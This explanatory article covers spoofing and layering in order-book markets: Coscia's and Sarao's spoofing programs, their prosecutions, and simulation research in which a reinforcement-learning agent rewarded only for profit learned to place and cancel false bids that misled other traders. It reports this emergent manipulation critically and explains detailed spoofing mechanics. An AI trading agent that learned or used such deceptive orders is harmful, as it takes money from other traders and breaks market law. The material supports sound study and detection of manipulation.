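# Market manipulation learned by reinforcement-learning trading agents

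## What are spoofing, layering and price manipulation, and how does a trading agent learn?

Market manipulation is conduct that distorts the price of a financial asset, or other traders' view of its supply and demand, so that the manipulator can trade on better terms than an undisturbed market would give. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) quotes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition, which refers to "intentional or willful conduct" and so assumes a person with a plan. That wording fits badly with trading programs that learn by themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards whatever raised the score. If the program trades and the score is its profit, training can end in a manipulative strategy that nobody wrote or asked for. In a simulated stock market described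 in *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), an agent trained only to maximise profit learned spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them.

### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to match buyers with sellers, according to the survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. It stays open until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. The order book lists all open limit orders. Traders can see it, but the public data do not show who placed each order.

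Here is a small invented book for one share:

| Price (dollars) | Shares buyers are bidding for | Shares sellers are offering |
|---|---|---|
| 10.04 | | 500 |
| 10.03 | | 400 |
| 10.02 | | 300 |
| 10.00 | 300 | |
| 9.99 | 400 | |
| 9.98 | 500 | |

Suppose the best bid is 10.00 and the best ask is 10.02. The two-cent gap is the spread, and the halfway point, 10.01, is the mid price. An impatient buyer pays 10.02 and an impatient seller gets 10.00, so the spread is what traders pay to trade immediately. A market maker, who quotes prices on both sides all day, earns the spread.

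A market order to buy 500 shares would take all 300 shares offered at 10.02 and 200 of those offered at 10.03, at an average price of 10.024. It would raise the best ask by a cent, and this shift is the order's price impact. A limit order to buy at 10.01 would become the new best bid and halve the spread without any trade taking place.

Traders sum up the tilt of a book in one number, the order-book imbalance:

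$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{V_b - V_a}{V_b + V_a}$$

where *V_b* is the volume waiting to buy and *V_a* the volume waiting to sell. It runs from −1 (all sellers) to 1 (all buyers), and in the book above it is 0. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, count only the orders at the best bid and the best ask. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, concedes that this choice is arbitrary but expects the same patterns if one counts deeper levels too.

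### One spoof from start to finish

US commodities law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. The example below uses invented prices and quantities but follows the sequence Byrd programmed into a simulated spoofer.

1. The spoofer buys 300 shares at 10.02 with a market order, for 3,006 dollars. New sell orders soon refill that price and the book looks as it did before.
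2. The spoofer places a limit order to buy 5,000 shares at 9.99, one cent below the best bid. Sellers will deal first with the buyers at 10.00, so the big order will probably not trade. It is there for show. Waiting buy orders now come to 6,200 shares against 1,200 on offer, and the imbalance over all the prices shown has gone from 0 to 0.68.
3. Traders who watch the book take this for real demand and expect a rise. Some buy at once and use up the offers at 10.02, 10.03 and 10.04. Others raise their bids. The best bid climbs to 10.05, for 300 shares, and the best ask to 10.07.
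4. All the while the spoofer keeps cancelling the large order and placing it again a cent behind the best bid, so that real buyers always stand in front of it.
5. The spoofer sells the 300 shares at 10.05, receives 3,015 dollars, and cancels the large order.

The whole thing can be very quick. Wang and colleagues reproduce an alleged real example that took 0.6 seconds.

The spoofer has made 9 dollars, or three cents a share. Suppose the book settles back around its old mid price of 10.01 now that the false demand is gone. The people who bought the spoofer's 300 shares at 10.05 have then lost four cents a share, or 12 dollars. Nine of those dollars went to the spoofer, and three went to whoever sold the spoofer the shares at a cent above the mid price. Other traders who bought as the price rose also lost money to the people who sold to them.

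The spoofer can lose money if somebody trades with the large order. If an investor sells 1,300 shares just before step 5, the buyers at 10.05 take 300 and the spoofer takes the other 1,000 at 10.04. Once the price is back at 10.01, the spoofer has lost 30 dollars on those shares, more than three times what the spoof would have earned.

A spoof can also be profitable without moving the price, and Cartea and colleagues study this case. Suppose a trader wants to sell 300 shares and could get 10.00 a share immediately. Instead, the trader places a genuine limit order to sell at 10.02 and a large false order to buy. The false order leads other traders to expect a rise, so they buy at 10.02 rather than wait. The spoofer gains the spread of two cents a share at their expense.

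Layering is spoofing with several orders stacked at different prices. Instead of bidding for 5,000 shares at 9.99, the spoofer might bid for 1,500 at 9.99, 1,500 at 9.98 and 2,000 at 9.97. The total is the same, but no single order is unusually large, and because the order book is anonymous, the bids could appear to come from several independent buyers. Regulators do not always distinguish between the two practices. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) describe both together as "multiple or large orders" on one side of the book, often away from the best prices, which the trader removes after trading on the other side.

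### Why a displayed order moves other traders

Spoofing works only on people and programs that read the order book. They read it because an imbalance between buy and sell orders usually helps predict the next price move. According to Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), traders react to imbalance because they take it as a sign that more investors now want to buy than to sell, or the reverse. The paper cites a survey by the Dutch markets regulator in which trading firms reported that their algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs and that imbalance is among the key ones.

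The same paper measures the habit on Nasdaq in April 2023. In its terms, a book is buy-heavy when the imbalance is above one third and sell-heavy when it is below minus one third. The table shows the arrival rate of market buy orders in each condition. The last two columns show that rate multiplied by the average order size.

| Stock | Buy orders per second, sell-heavy book | Buy orders per second, buy-heavy book | Shares bought per second, sell-heavy book | Shares bought per second, buy-heavy book |
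|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.060 | 0.525 | 8.7 | 32.7 |
| Amazon | 0.067 | 0.447 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Cisco | 0.008 | 0.101 | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| Intel | 0.014 | 0.138 | 3.0 | 19.8 |
| Microsoft | 0.297 | 0.461 | 21.4 | 9.5 |
| Tesla | 0.532 | 0.773 | 70.4 | 20.5 |

For Apple, buyers arrive almost nine times as often when the order book is buy-heavy. Sellers do the opposite, placing 0.606 orders a second when the book is sell-heavy and 0.058 when it is buy-heavy. For Microsoft and Tesla, buyers arrive only about one and a half times as often when the book is buy-heavy.

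However, buy orders are smaller when the book is buy-heavy (for Apple, 62 shares on average against 146). Cartea and colleagues write that the net effect is still more buying, but their figures support this for only four of the six stocks. For Microsoft and Tesla, the number of shares bought per second falls. This probably matters less to a spoofer than it seems to, because one incoming order is enough to fill a small waiting order, and the paper's estimated fill probabilities move in the expected direction for all six stocks.

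A bigger limitation is that these are only correlations. Real demand both tilts the order book and brings buyers into the market, so we cannot tell from the table how many of the extra buyers a false order would have attracted. Lee, Eom and Park (2013) had better evidence on this from Korea Exchange records that identify each trader. Cartea and colleagues report that the 2013 study found substantial extra profits from spoofing.

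### Orders, trades and false information

Economists class spoofing and layering as quote-based manipulation, which uses orders to mislead other traders. García Arenas defines spoofing more narrowly. In his model, the trader is sometimes happy for the large order to fill, because the lopsided order book makes the shares easy to resell. He uses "spoofing" only for cases where the trader would prefer that the order not fill.

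Trade-based manipulation moves the price with real purchases and sales, which tends to lose money on its own. In the book above, buying 500 shares costs 5,012 dollars and selling them straight back into the waiting bids brings in 4,998, a loss of 14 dollars. To profit, the manipulator needs some other advantage. Other traders might chase the rise and buy the shares at a higher price. The manipulator might hold a second contract whose value depends on a benchmark, a published figure computed from market prices, and gain more on that contract than the trades cost. Or price impact might be lopsided in a way that a schedule of trades can exploit. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) names non-linear impact, where the price response is not proportional to the size of the trade, as one potential source of manipulation.

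Information-based manipulation uses false or misleading statements. For example, someone might invent a takeover rumour to raise a share's price just before selling. A program whose only outputs are orders cannot do this, so any manipulation it learns has to work through its orders or its trades.

### How a trading agent learns

Byrd's trading agent illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the agent's description of its situation, in this case a few yes-or-no facts: whether it holds shares, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. The *actions* are what it can do, including buying at once, placing a limit order slightly below the current price, cancelling all open orders, selling, and doing nothing. The *reward* is the gain or loss in dollars when it sells, minus a small charge for every message it sends to the exchange.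 The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule.

Nothing in that list refers to what other traders believe. Each action is also ordinary, since honest traders place and cancel limit orders all day.

Byrd used Q-learning, probably the most common method of the kind. The program keeps a table with one entry, *Q(s, a)*, for every pair of a state *s* and an action *a*. The entry estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each move the program compares the old entry with what has just happened, namely the reward it received plus the best entry available in the new state, and shifts the entry part of the way towards that figure:

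$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward and *s′* is the new state. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate *α* sets how much each update changes the entry. Byrd lowers the learning rate as the same state-action pair recurs, to a minimum of 0.1.

In the spoof above, suppose the agent has already learned that selling is worth 9 dollars when it holds shares, it has large bids waiting and the price has risen. One stage earlier, it holds shares, has no open orders and places the large bids. This incurs a charge of 10 cents, so the immediate reward is −0.10. With *γ* at 0.9, *α* at 0.5 and an old entry of 0, the new entry is half of (−0.10 + 0.9 × 9), which is 4. Repeating the experience raises the entry to 6, and further repetitions bring it close to 8. The bids never trade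 or earn anything, but placing them has gained value because of what tends to happen next, and the table does not record why the price rose.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out about the others, so training includes *exploration*. One common scheme picks a random action some fixed share of the time. Another, Boltzmann exploration, picks every action at random but makes those with higher entries more likely. Exploration matters a good deal for spoofing because the agent has to buy, bid, wait and sell in that order a few times by chance before any value can pass back to the earlier actions. A given agent may therefore fail to find a manipulative strategy even if it is profitable. When an agent does find one, the question remains how much the designer's choice of actions and reward helped it.

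A table is practical only when there are few states. If the states include exact prices and quantities, there are far too many to list, so a neural network estimates the table's entries instead. This is one form of deep reinforcement learning.

### Simulated markets and the traders in them

Historical data are poorly suited to training agents to manipulate a market. A backtest runs a strategy against recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does, so a false order can't mislead other traders. Researchers instead use agent-based simulations, which are artificial markets where many programmed traders react to one another. This approach became popular in the early 1990s with the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market.

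*A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mascioli, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent market simulator. Traders arrive at random times. Each sees the current best prices and a possibly noisy estimate of the asset's value, and may then place an order. The simulator matches whatever orders it can, then skips to the next arrival. The learning agent gets its reward only when it next arrives, after other traders have had a chance to respond to its last order. Training takes many simulated sessions, and one of the paper's agents went through three million.

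A few types of trader turn up again and again:

- Random traders, or "zero-intelligence" traders, ask for a random margin over their own valuation and ignore the book. *Econophysics* (2009) traces the name to Gode and Sunder in 1993.
- Value traders buy when the price is below their own estimate of the asset's worth and sell when it is above.
- Book readers come in at least two designs. Byrd's predict short-term price moves from the order book. Those of Wang and colleagues estimate from recent orders how likely an offer at each price is to trade, and pick the price with the best expected gain.
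- Momentum traders follow the recent trend. In *Get Real* (2019) they buy when the average of the last 20 mid prices is above the average of the last 50, and sell when it is below.
- Market makers keep renewing their quotes on both sides.

The mix of traders matters a great deal. Byrd's market holds 500 random traders, 500 value traders and just 10 book readers, and without those 10 no trader would react to a false order. One could fairly object that a designer who adds book readers is supplying the traders a spoofer can fool. Wang and colleagues partly answer this objection by letting simulated traders settle on reading or ignoring the book, depending on which was more profitable. In a range of markets without a spoofer, reading the book prevailed. When they added a spoofer, some traders still did better by reading the book, though fewer than before.

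## How did the spoofing programs in the Coscia and Sarao cases work?

The best-documented spoofing programs were commissioned deliberately. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader from New Jersey, and Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, each hired programmers to automate placing and cancelling large orders. Both traded futures, contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. Court records describe their software in detail, including what they asked their programmers to build.

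### The ban and its intent element

Congress banned spoofing in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which added a clause to the Commodity Exchange Act, the law governing US futures markets. The clause prohibits any trading or conduct on a regulated exchange that is spoofing, is "of the character of" spoofing, or is "commonly known to the trade as" spoofing. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...".

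The definition sets no minimum order size and no time limit for the cancellation. It also does not require any effect on the price, as the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), its ruling on the first criminal prosecution under the ban. Prosecutors must prove that the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order, so a trader who places an order in good faith and then changes their mind has not spoofed.

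Each criminal count carries up to ten years in prison. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, can also bring civil cases. Even in those cases, it must show a degree of intent "beyond recklessness", according to *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding.

Spoofing cases depend heavily on the trader's intent because cancelling orders is normal. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders.

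### Coscia's two programs

Coscia had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. He ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and on ICE Futures Europe in London. The U.S. Department of Justice's *High-Frequency Trader Indicted For Manipulating Commodities Futures Markets In First Federal Prosecution* describes the charges, which covered markets including gold, soybean oil and the euro. According to the indictment, the programs looked for stable prices and low volume at the best bid and ask, and sometimes sent a "ping order" for one contract to test the market.

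Once conditions were right, the programs went through these steps:

1. They placed a small order that Coscia wanted to trade, for example an order to buy.
2. Within milliseconds they placed several large orders on the other side of the book, each at a price closer to the small order.
3. They cancelled all the large orders as soon as the small order had traded in full, or any large order had traded even in part, or a set time had run out.
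4. They repeated the whole sequence in the opposite direction, to sell what they had just bought.

The rule that cancelled the rest of a large order once part of it had traded is the hardest to explain innocently. Someone who wants to sell 50 contracts would not normally withdraw the other 47 because three had sold. Coscia's program had no such rule for its small orders, and when one traded in part, it left the rest in place.

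Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Coscia 903,176 dollars for his trading in London. Its *Final Notice* (2013) gives the times of one trade in Brent crude oil. Prices are in dollars a barrel, and each contract is for 1,000 barrels.

| Milliseconds from start | What Coscia's program did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Bid for 17 contracts at 115.86, the best bid (best ask: 115.88) |
| 23 | Offered 122 contracts at 115.89 |
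| 122 | Offered 85 at 115.88 |
| 231 | Offered 54 at 115.87 |
| 232–234 | Bought 17 at 115.86 |
| 257–265 | Cancelled its offers of 261 contracts |
| 294 | Offered 17 at 115.88 (best bid: 115.84, best ask: 115.86) |
| 316 | Bid for 99 at 115.82 |
| 423 | Bid for 88 at 115.83 |
| 550 | Bid for 122 at 115.86 |
| 579 | Sold 17 at 115.88 |
| 593–609 | Cancelled its bids for 309 contracts |

Coscia made $340 in about 0.6 seconds by displaying false orders for 570 contracts. He gained two cents a barrel on 17,000 barrels.

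In the first half of this trade, he bought at 115.86, which was already the best bid when he started, so he did not need the price to move. The false offers led someone to sell at that price instead of holding out for 115.88, much as in the case that Cartea and colleagues model. The second half did depend on a price move, because by then the best bid and the best ask had both dropped two cents, and the false bids helped bring them back up.

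Coscia made little each time but repeated the strategy often. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the six transactions behind the US spoofing counts earned him 1,070 dollars in total. He placed more than 450,000 large orders and made a total profit of 1.4 million dollars, or about three dollars per large order. Over six weeks in London, the strategy made him 217,510 dollars on Brent but lost him 9,350 on gas oil.

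### What the jury heard

Coscia's trial began in October 2015 and lasted seven days. The jury convicted him on all counts, six of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were meant to "pump" the market. Park understood "pump" to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He also explained the three conditions for cancelling orders and said he had designed the large orders to avoid being filled.

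The trading records matched his account. The table gives the share of orders that traded. The Brent figures come from the FCA and count only orders that traded in full.

| Market | Small orders | Large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| ICE Futures Europe | about 52% | 0.5% |
| Brent crude on ICE | 44.5% | 0.1% |

The gap between the fill rates of Coscia's large and small orders was unusual, though a low fill rate alone would not have been. John Redman, a compliance director at the exchange group that runs ICE, testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader his team had looked at in that period who cancelled large orders at a different rate from small ones. His large orders were also open more briefly. Only 0.57% of them stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other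 high-frequency traders' large orders.

Coscia maintained that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded with them. In an earlier deposition, he said he had watched the screen for a long time, noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, and had a program built around that pattern. Asked why only the large orders were set to cancel when they were at risk of trading, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that this was less risky.

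Coscia's story is not absurd, because the pattern he described is close to the one Cartea and colleagues later measured on Nasdaq, and a trader can exploit it without thinking about why it holds. But Park testified that Coscia had told him what the orders were for.

### The appeal

On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban was too vague to enforce because traders had no agreed definition of spoofing and neither Congress nor the CFTC had supplied one. The Seventh Circuit replied that the words in brackets in the statute defined it. Coscia also argued that prosecutors could single out almost any high-frequency trader, because such traders cancel so many orders. The court answered that the ban so clearly covered his own conduct that he could not raise this objection on behalf of others. It added that prosecutors can charge only people they believe a jury will find had intended from the start to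 cancel their orders.

It was harder to explain how Coscia's large orders differed from lawful orders that also carry instructions to cancel, such as fill-or-kill orders, which cancel unless they trade in full immediately. The court answered that traders design those orders to trade under certain conditions, whereas Coscia designed his to avoid trading. The distinction isn't absolute, because a fast enough trader could trade with his large orders, and a few did. But a fill-or-kill order cancels when too few people want to trade with it, while Coscia's program cancelled his large orders when someone started to trade with them.

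Coscia similarly argued against the fraud counts that an order anyone can trade against cannot be a deception. The court said he had confused "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". The orders were real, but they gave a false picture of where the market was going.

The appeals judges accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved intent, but they thought the cancelling rules, Park's testimony and the fill rates together were easily enough. They had to decide only whether a rational jury could have convicted Coscia, so they did not independently find him guilty. The Supreme Court declined to take up the case in 2018.

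### Sarao's layering program

Sarao traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares. Traders could see the ten best prices on each side of the order book. The smallest price step, or tick, was a quarter of an index point.

Sarao's main program placed four to six large sell orders at neighbouring prices, usually starting three or four ticks above the best ask. When the market moved, the program moved all the orders with it, on average within half a second. This kept them visible to other traders but unlikely to be filled, because cheaper offers would be filled first. While the false orders pushed the price down, Sarao typically sold contracts and bought them back slightly lower. After he switched the program off, the price tended to recover, and he often bought contracts and sold them slightly higher.

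The CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), whose findings Sarao admitted, gives figures for the period from April 2010 to April 2015, with some gaps:

- He switched the program on 3,653 times, for about seven minutes at a time.
- The false offers came to about 2,000 contracts on average, with a face value of 129 million dollars.
- The E-mini fell by slightly more than one tick, on average, while the program was running.
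- Of 19,888 layered orders, only 90 traded even in part.
- His real trades earned at least 1.7 times as much per contract as when he had no false orders open.
- The program brought him at least 9.7 million dollars.

The comparison of profits suggests that the program helped Sarao but does not prove it, because he chose when to switch it on and may have picked moments when he would have profited anyway.

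He also used cruder methods. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), the indictment against him, describes how, in March 2014, he bid for 2,000 contracts at 1,839.25 and, a fifth of a second later, offered to sell 169 at 1,839.50. He sold about 20 of them and cancelled the bid within a second. Four seconds after the first bid, he placed it again, sold the remaining contracts within a millisecond, and cancelled the bid again.

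Sarao's emails left little doubt that he wanted software for spoofing. In January 2009 he told a programmer that they needed to make the software "workable in terms of me moving the market". A week later he wrote that when he was short, and so stood to gain from a fall in price, he wanted to "spoof" the market down. He asked for a way to vary the order sizes, because otherwise people would notice and make "my spoofing pointless". He complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning that other traders were trading against his false orders, which cost him money. To prevent this, he asked for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order when the market price came near it.

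When exchanges asked Sarao about his cancellations, he gave a different account. According to the indictment, he told the German exchange Eurex in 2010 that he entered and deleted every order by hand and used no program to reduce the chance that his orders would trade. In 2014 he described himself to the FCA as "an old school point and click prop trader".

Police arrested Sarao in April 2015, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted making at least $12.8 million illegally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In the CFTC's civil case, he accepted a $25.74 million penalty, repayment of a further $12.87 million and a permanent trading ban, Mondaq reports.

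Sarao originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. He had already spent four months in a London jail when Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to one year of home detention in January 2020. Prosecutors had asked her not to send him back to prison because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

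### Did Sarao cause the flash crash?

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, was already down more than 300 points when it lost another 600 between 1:42 and 1:47 p.m. Chicago time. Most stocks recovered within a quarter of an hour.

The indictment accuses Sarao of contributing to the crash by unbalancing the E-mini order book. He ran the layering program continuously from 11:17 until 1:40. By the end, his false offers totaled 3,600 contracts, nearly as many as all the bids in the book combined. They made up 20% to 29% of all offers during that time, and the E-mini fell by 3.61%. He also placed 135 other large sell orders between 12:33 and 1:45 and cancelled about 132 of them. A joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission had already named order-book imbalance as one cause of the crash.

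The timing counts against this theory, because Sarao cancelled his layered orders at 1:40:12, before the steepest fall. The joint report, published in September 2010, gave a more direct explanation. At 1:32 a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, and therefore the algorithm's target selling rate. The E-mini dropped about 3% in four minutes and began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

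Sarao's record on other days is also evidence against his having played a large role in the crash. One tick was about 0.02% of the E-mini's price at the time, so the program's average effect was tiny compared with the crash. On 27 April 2010, nine days before the crash, he used the program for a total of 212 minutes without setting off anything similar. The 3.61% fall on 6 May does not measure his influence, because fears about Greek government debt were pushing prices down all day.

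He may still have made the market more fragile. Buyers who saw heavy selling for more than two hours could have withdrawn before the mutual fund company's order arrived, and they might not have returned as soon as his offers disappeared. His other large sell orders continued into the crash. The evidence is consistent with him making a falling market somewhat worse, but it does not show that his trading was necessary for the crash.

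Sarao admitted to manipulating the E-mini on the day of the flash crash, one of at least 12 days listed in Hedgeweek's *Flash crash trader Sarao admits CFTC charges and pleads guilty*. That is a narrower admission than causing the crash. Judge Kendall nevertheless insisted on further punishment because Sarao had endangered the global economy, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

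### The programmer on trial

The layering program kept false orders away from the best price. Sarao also wanted to place them at the best price, where they would be more noticeable and much more likely to trade. In 2011 he turned to Jitesh Thakkar, who ran the Chicago software company Edge Financial Technologies, for help with this.

Thakkar's solution used the exchange's queueing rule. When several traders offer the same price, the CME fills the earliest order first. If a trader increases the size of an order, it moves to the back of the queue. Suppose Sarao is offering 299 contracts at the best ask and someone else offers 20 at the same price. The program raises Sarao's order to 300, which puts it behind the new order. As long as others keep joining the queue, he can stay near the back with little risk of a sale. The CFTC counted at least 2,136 such orders between January 2012 and October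 2013.

Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jitesh Thakkar* (2018) quotes his notes on the queueing function and a line about Sarao from a draft contract, "he doesn't want to be hit on the join orders". The join orders were those the program added at the best price. Thakkar's company had received $24,200 for the work. He had also served on a CFTC advisory subcommittee on automated trading.

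The central question at trial was whether Thakkar knew what the software was for, according to a law firm's account, Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019). Prosecutors stressed his expertise and his close work with Sarao, who testified for them. Thakkar's lawyer compared him to someone who sells a mobile phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal. The comparison is generous to Thakkar, because a phone has many ordinary uses, while it is hard to think of a good reason for a trader to keep giving up his place in a queue. But a strange request does not prove that the programmer understood and shared the customer's purpose.

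Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because he saw no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury then split ten to two in Thakkar's favour on the other counts. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the Justice Department dropped the case in April 2019. A Connecticut jury had acquitted another trader, Andre Flotron, the year before, so Coscia's was the only one of the department's first three spoofing trials to end in a conviction. Enforcement continued, and in September 2020 the CFTC ordered JPMorgan Chase to pay 920.2 million dollars because its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders. This was the CFTC's largest penalty up to then.

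### How prosecutors prove intent from code

Park and Thakkar each wrote software that kept large orders from being filled, on instructions from a trader who used it to spoof. Park could tell a jury what Coscia had asked for. Thakkar was himself on trial, so the prosecution had to prove what he knew, which it could not do just by showing what Sarao wanted.

The code was strong evidence in these cases because someone had specified it in advance. A human trader who cancels a large order can claim to have changed his mind. Coscia could make that claim much less plausibly, because his conditions for cancelling were set before the order went out. Sarao's "cancel if close" request was damaging for the same reason. Even so, a rule that cancels an order when it is about to trade could be a clumsy attempt to limit risk, which is roughly how Coscia explained his. Prosecutors answered that explanation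 with the words "decoy" and "pump" from Park's testimony, and "spoof" from Sarao's own emails.

If a program rewarded for profit learned to cancel orders in the same way, it could produce the same lopsided fill rates. But a court might have no specification, no incriminating email and no testimony from a programmer who had heard the plan, so it would be unclear who, if anyone, was liable.

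## Has an agent told only to make a profit learned to spoof?

In one simulated market, an agent that Byrd trained to maximise its trading profit came to trade much like a spoofing program he had written by hand, and it earned more than that program at most order sizes. He writes that the agent "independently discovers spoofing as the optimal strategy", which is a stronger claim than his experiment supports. The agent found a profitable sequence of orders by itself, but he had supplied the individual steps, fixed the size of the orders, and included traders who react to the order book in the same way however much they lose.

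### The market and the hand-written spoofer

Byrd first had to check that spoofing was possible in his simulated market. He added a program that followed the spoofing sequence described earlier to a market of 500 random traders, 500 value traders and ten traders that read the order book. He ran the program for 960 simulated days, varying the size of the false bids and their distance from the best price, and ran a version without them for another 200 days.

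Spoofing was profitable at every setting, though smaller bids earned less because they drew less reaction from traders who read the order book. Distance made no difference within the range tested.

The spoofer was also faster than the book readers. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while theirs took between 21 and 399 microseconds, more than 600 times as long. A trader that fast can usually withdraw a false bid before anyone accepts it. The learning agents later had the same advantage.

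### How the detector recognises spoofing

Byrd also needed a way to tell whether an agent was spoofing. He recorded every order and cancellation, split each trader's record into blocks of 20 actions, and labelled a block as spoofing if it came from the hand-written spoofer. That gave him 2.6 million blocks, including 84,666 of spoofing. He then trained a neural network to score each block from 0 to 1. On about half a million blocks held back from training, the version he chose wrongly flagged 36 blocks and missed one spoofing block.

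Whether a set of actions looks like spoofing depends on their order. Buying shares, placing three bids, selling the shares and then cancelling the bids looks like spoofing, but the same eight actions do not if they are jumbled so that a bid and a cancellation come first and the purchase comes near the end.

The detector's only inputs are whether each action places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or to sell. Byrd left out price and quantity because they did not improve its accuracy, so it has no information on order size, although the contrast between large and small orders was central to the case against Coscia. It distinguishes one program's pattern of bids and cancellations from the patterns of the random traders, value traders and book readers around it. None of those was a market maker, who would also cancel and replace orders all day. An honest market maker might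 score high too, and the near-perfect test result cannot rule that out.

### From honest agents to one that spoofs

The learning agent's state consisted of seven yes-or-no facts. Three concerned its holdings, its open orders and its profit target. The other four were whether it had bought its shares at a good price, whether selling now would reach its loss limit, whether shares were currently cheap, and whether the market had moved since it placed its orders. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, cancel, sell or do nothing. A sixth action cancelled its open bids and placed them again at the new price level. Each purchase or bid was for a fixed number of shares. With seven facts and six actions, the agent's table of values had at most 768 entries.

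Byrd first wrote two fixed policies for these states and actions, one honest and one spoofing, to confirm that both could make money. He then trained a restricted learner with three of the actions and an unrestricted learner with all six. In each of ten runs, both learners trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more.

| Agent | Actions | Mean profit per day (dollars) | Detector score |
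|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | Buy, sell, cancel, wait | 517 | 0.000 |
| Restricted learner | Buy, sell, wait | 405 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | All six | 48,627 | 0.842 |
| Unrestricted learner | All six | 23,644 to 120,997, depending on bid size | 0.755 |

The restricted learner made money steadily, losing on only 5% of days, by an average of 195 dollars. Byrd stresses that it could not cancel orders, but it could not place limit orders either, so its score of zero is unsurprising. A learner that could place bids but not cancel them would have been a better comparison, because it would have shown whether cancelling makes the difference.

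The unrestricted learner's score of 0.755 is an average over six bid sizes. Byrd gives no breakdown, so most runs may have scored close to 1 and a few close to 0, or the typical run may have only partly resembled the hand-written spoofer. The learned policy is a table of 768 entries, which is small enough to print and would have resolved this better than any score.

### Who lost the money

The next table gives Byrd's figures for the unrestricted learner, in dollars per trader per day.

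| Shares per bid | Learner | Fastest book reader | Each of the other nine | Each value trader | Each random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 23,644 | 63,851 | −118,565 | 466 | 1,493 |
| 1,000 | 100,450 | 20,455 | −293,520 | 1,223 | 3,818 |
| 1,250 | 119,480 | −73,265 | −499,619 | 1,875 | 7,025 |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | −101,012 | −546,697 | 2,068 | 7,732 |
| 2,000 | 96,195 | −143,260 | −614,292 | 2,523 | 8,627 |
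| 2,500 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

The gains and losses in every row, multiplied by the number of traders in each group, sum to almost zero, so one group's losses can be traced to other groups' gains. With bids for 1,500 shares, the ten book readers together lost about $5.02 million a day. The learner received $121,000 of that, or 2.4%. Nearly all the rest went to the random and value traders, who had done nothing unusual.

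Byrd suggests that these bystanders gained because the book readers could no longer exploit them, but his own figures make that unlikely to be the main reason. When the honest fixed policy was trading, each value trader lost only 30 dollars a day and each random trader made 55. Avoiding a 30-dollar loss cannot explain a gain of 2,068 dollars. It is more likely that the book readers expected the price to rise and overpaid for shares that the others happened to be selling.

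These losses are better evidence of spoofing than the detector score, because they fell on the book readers, the only traders whose strategy depended on displayed orders.

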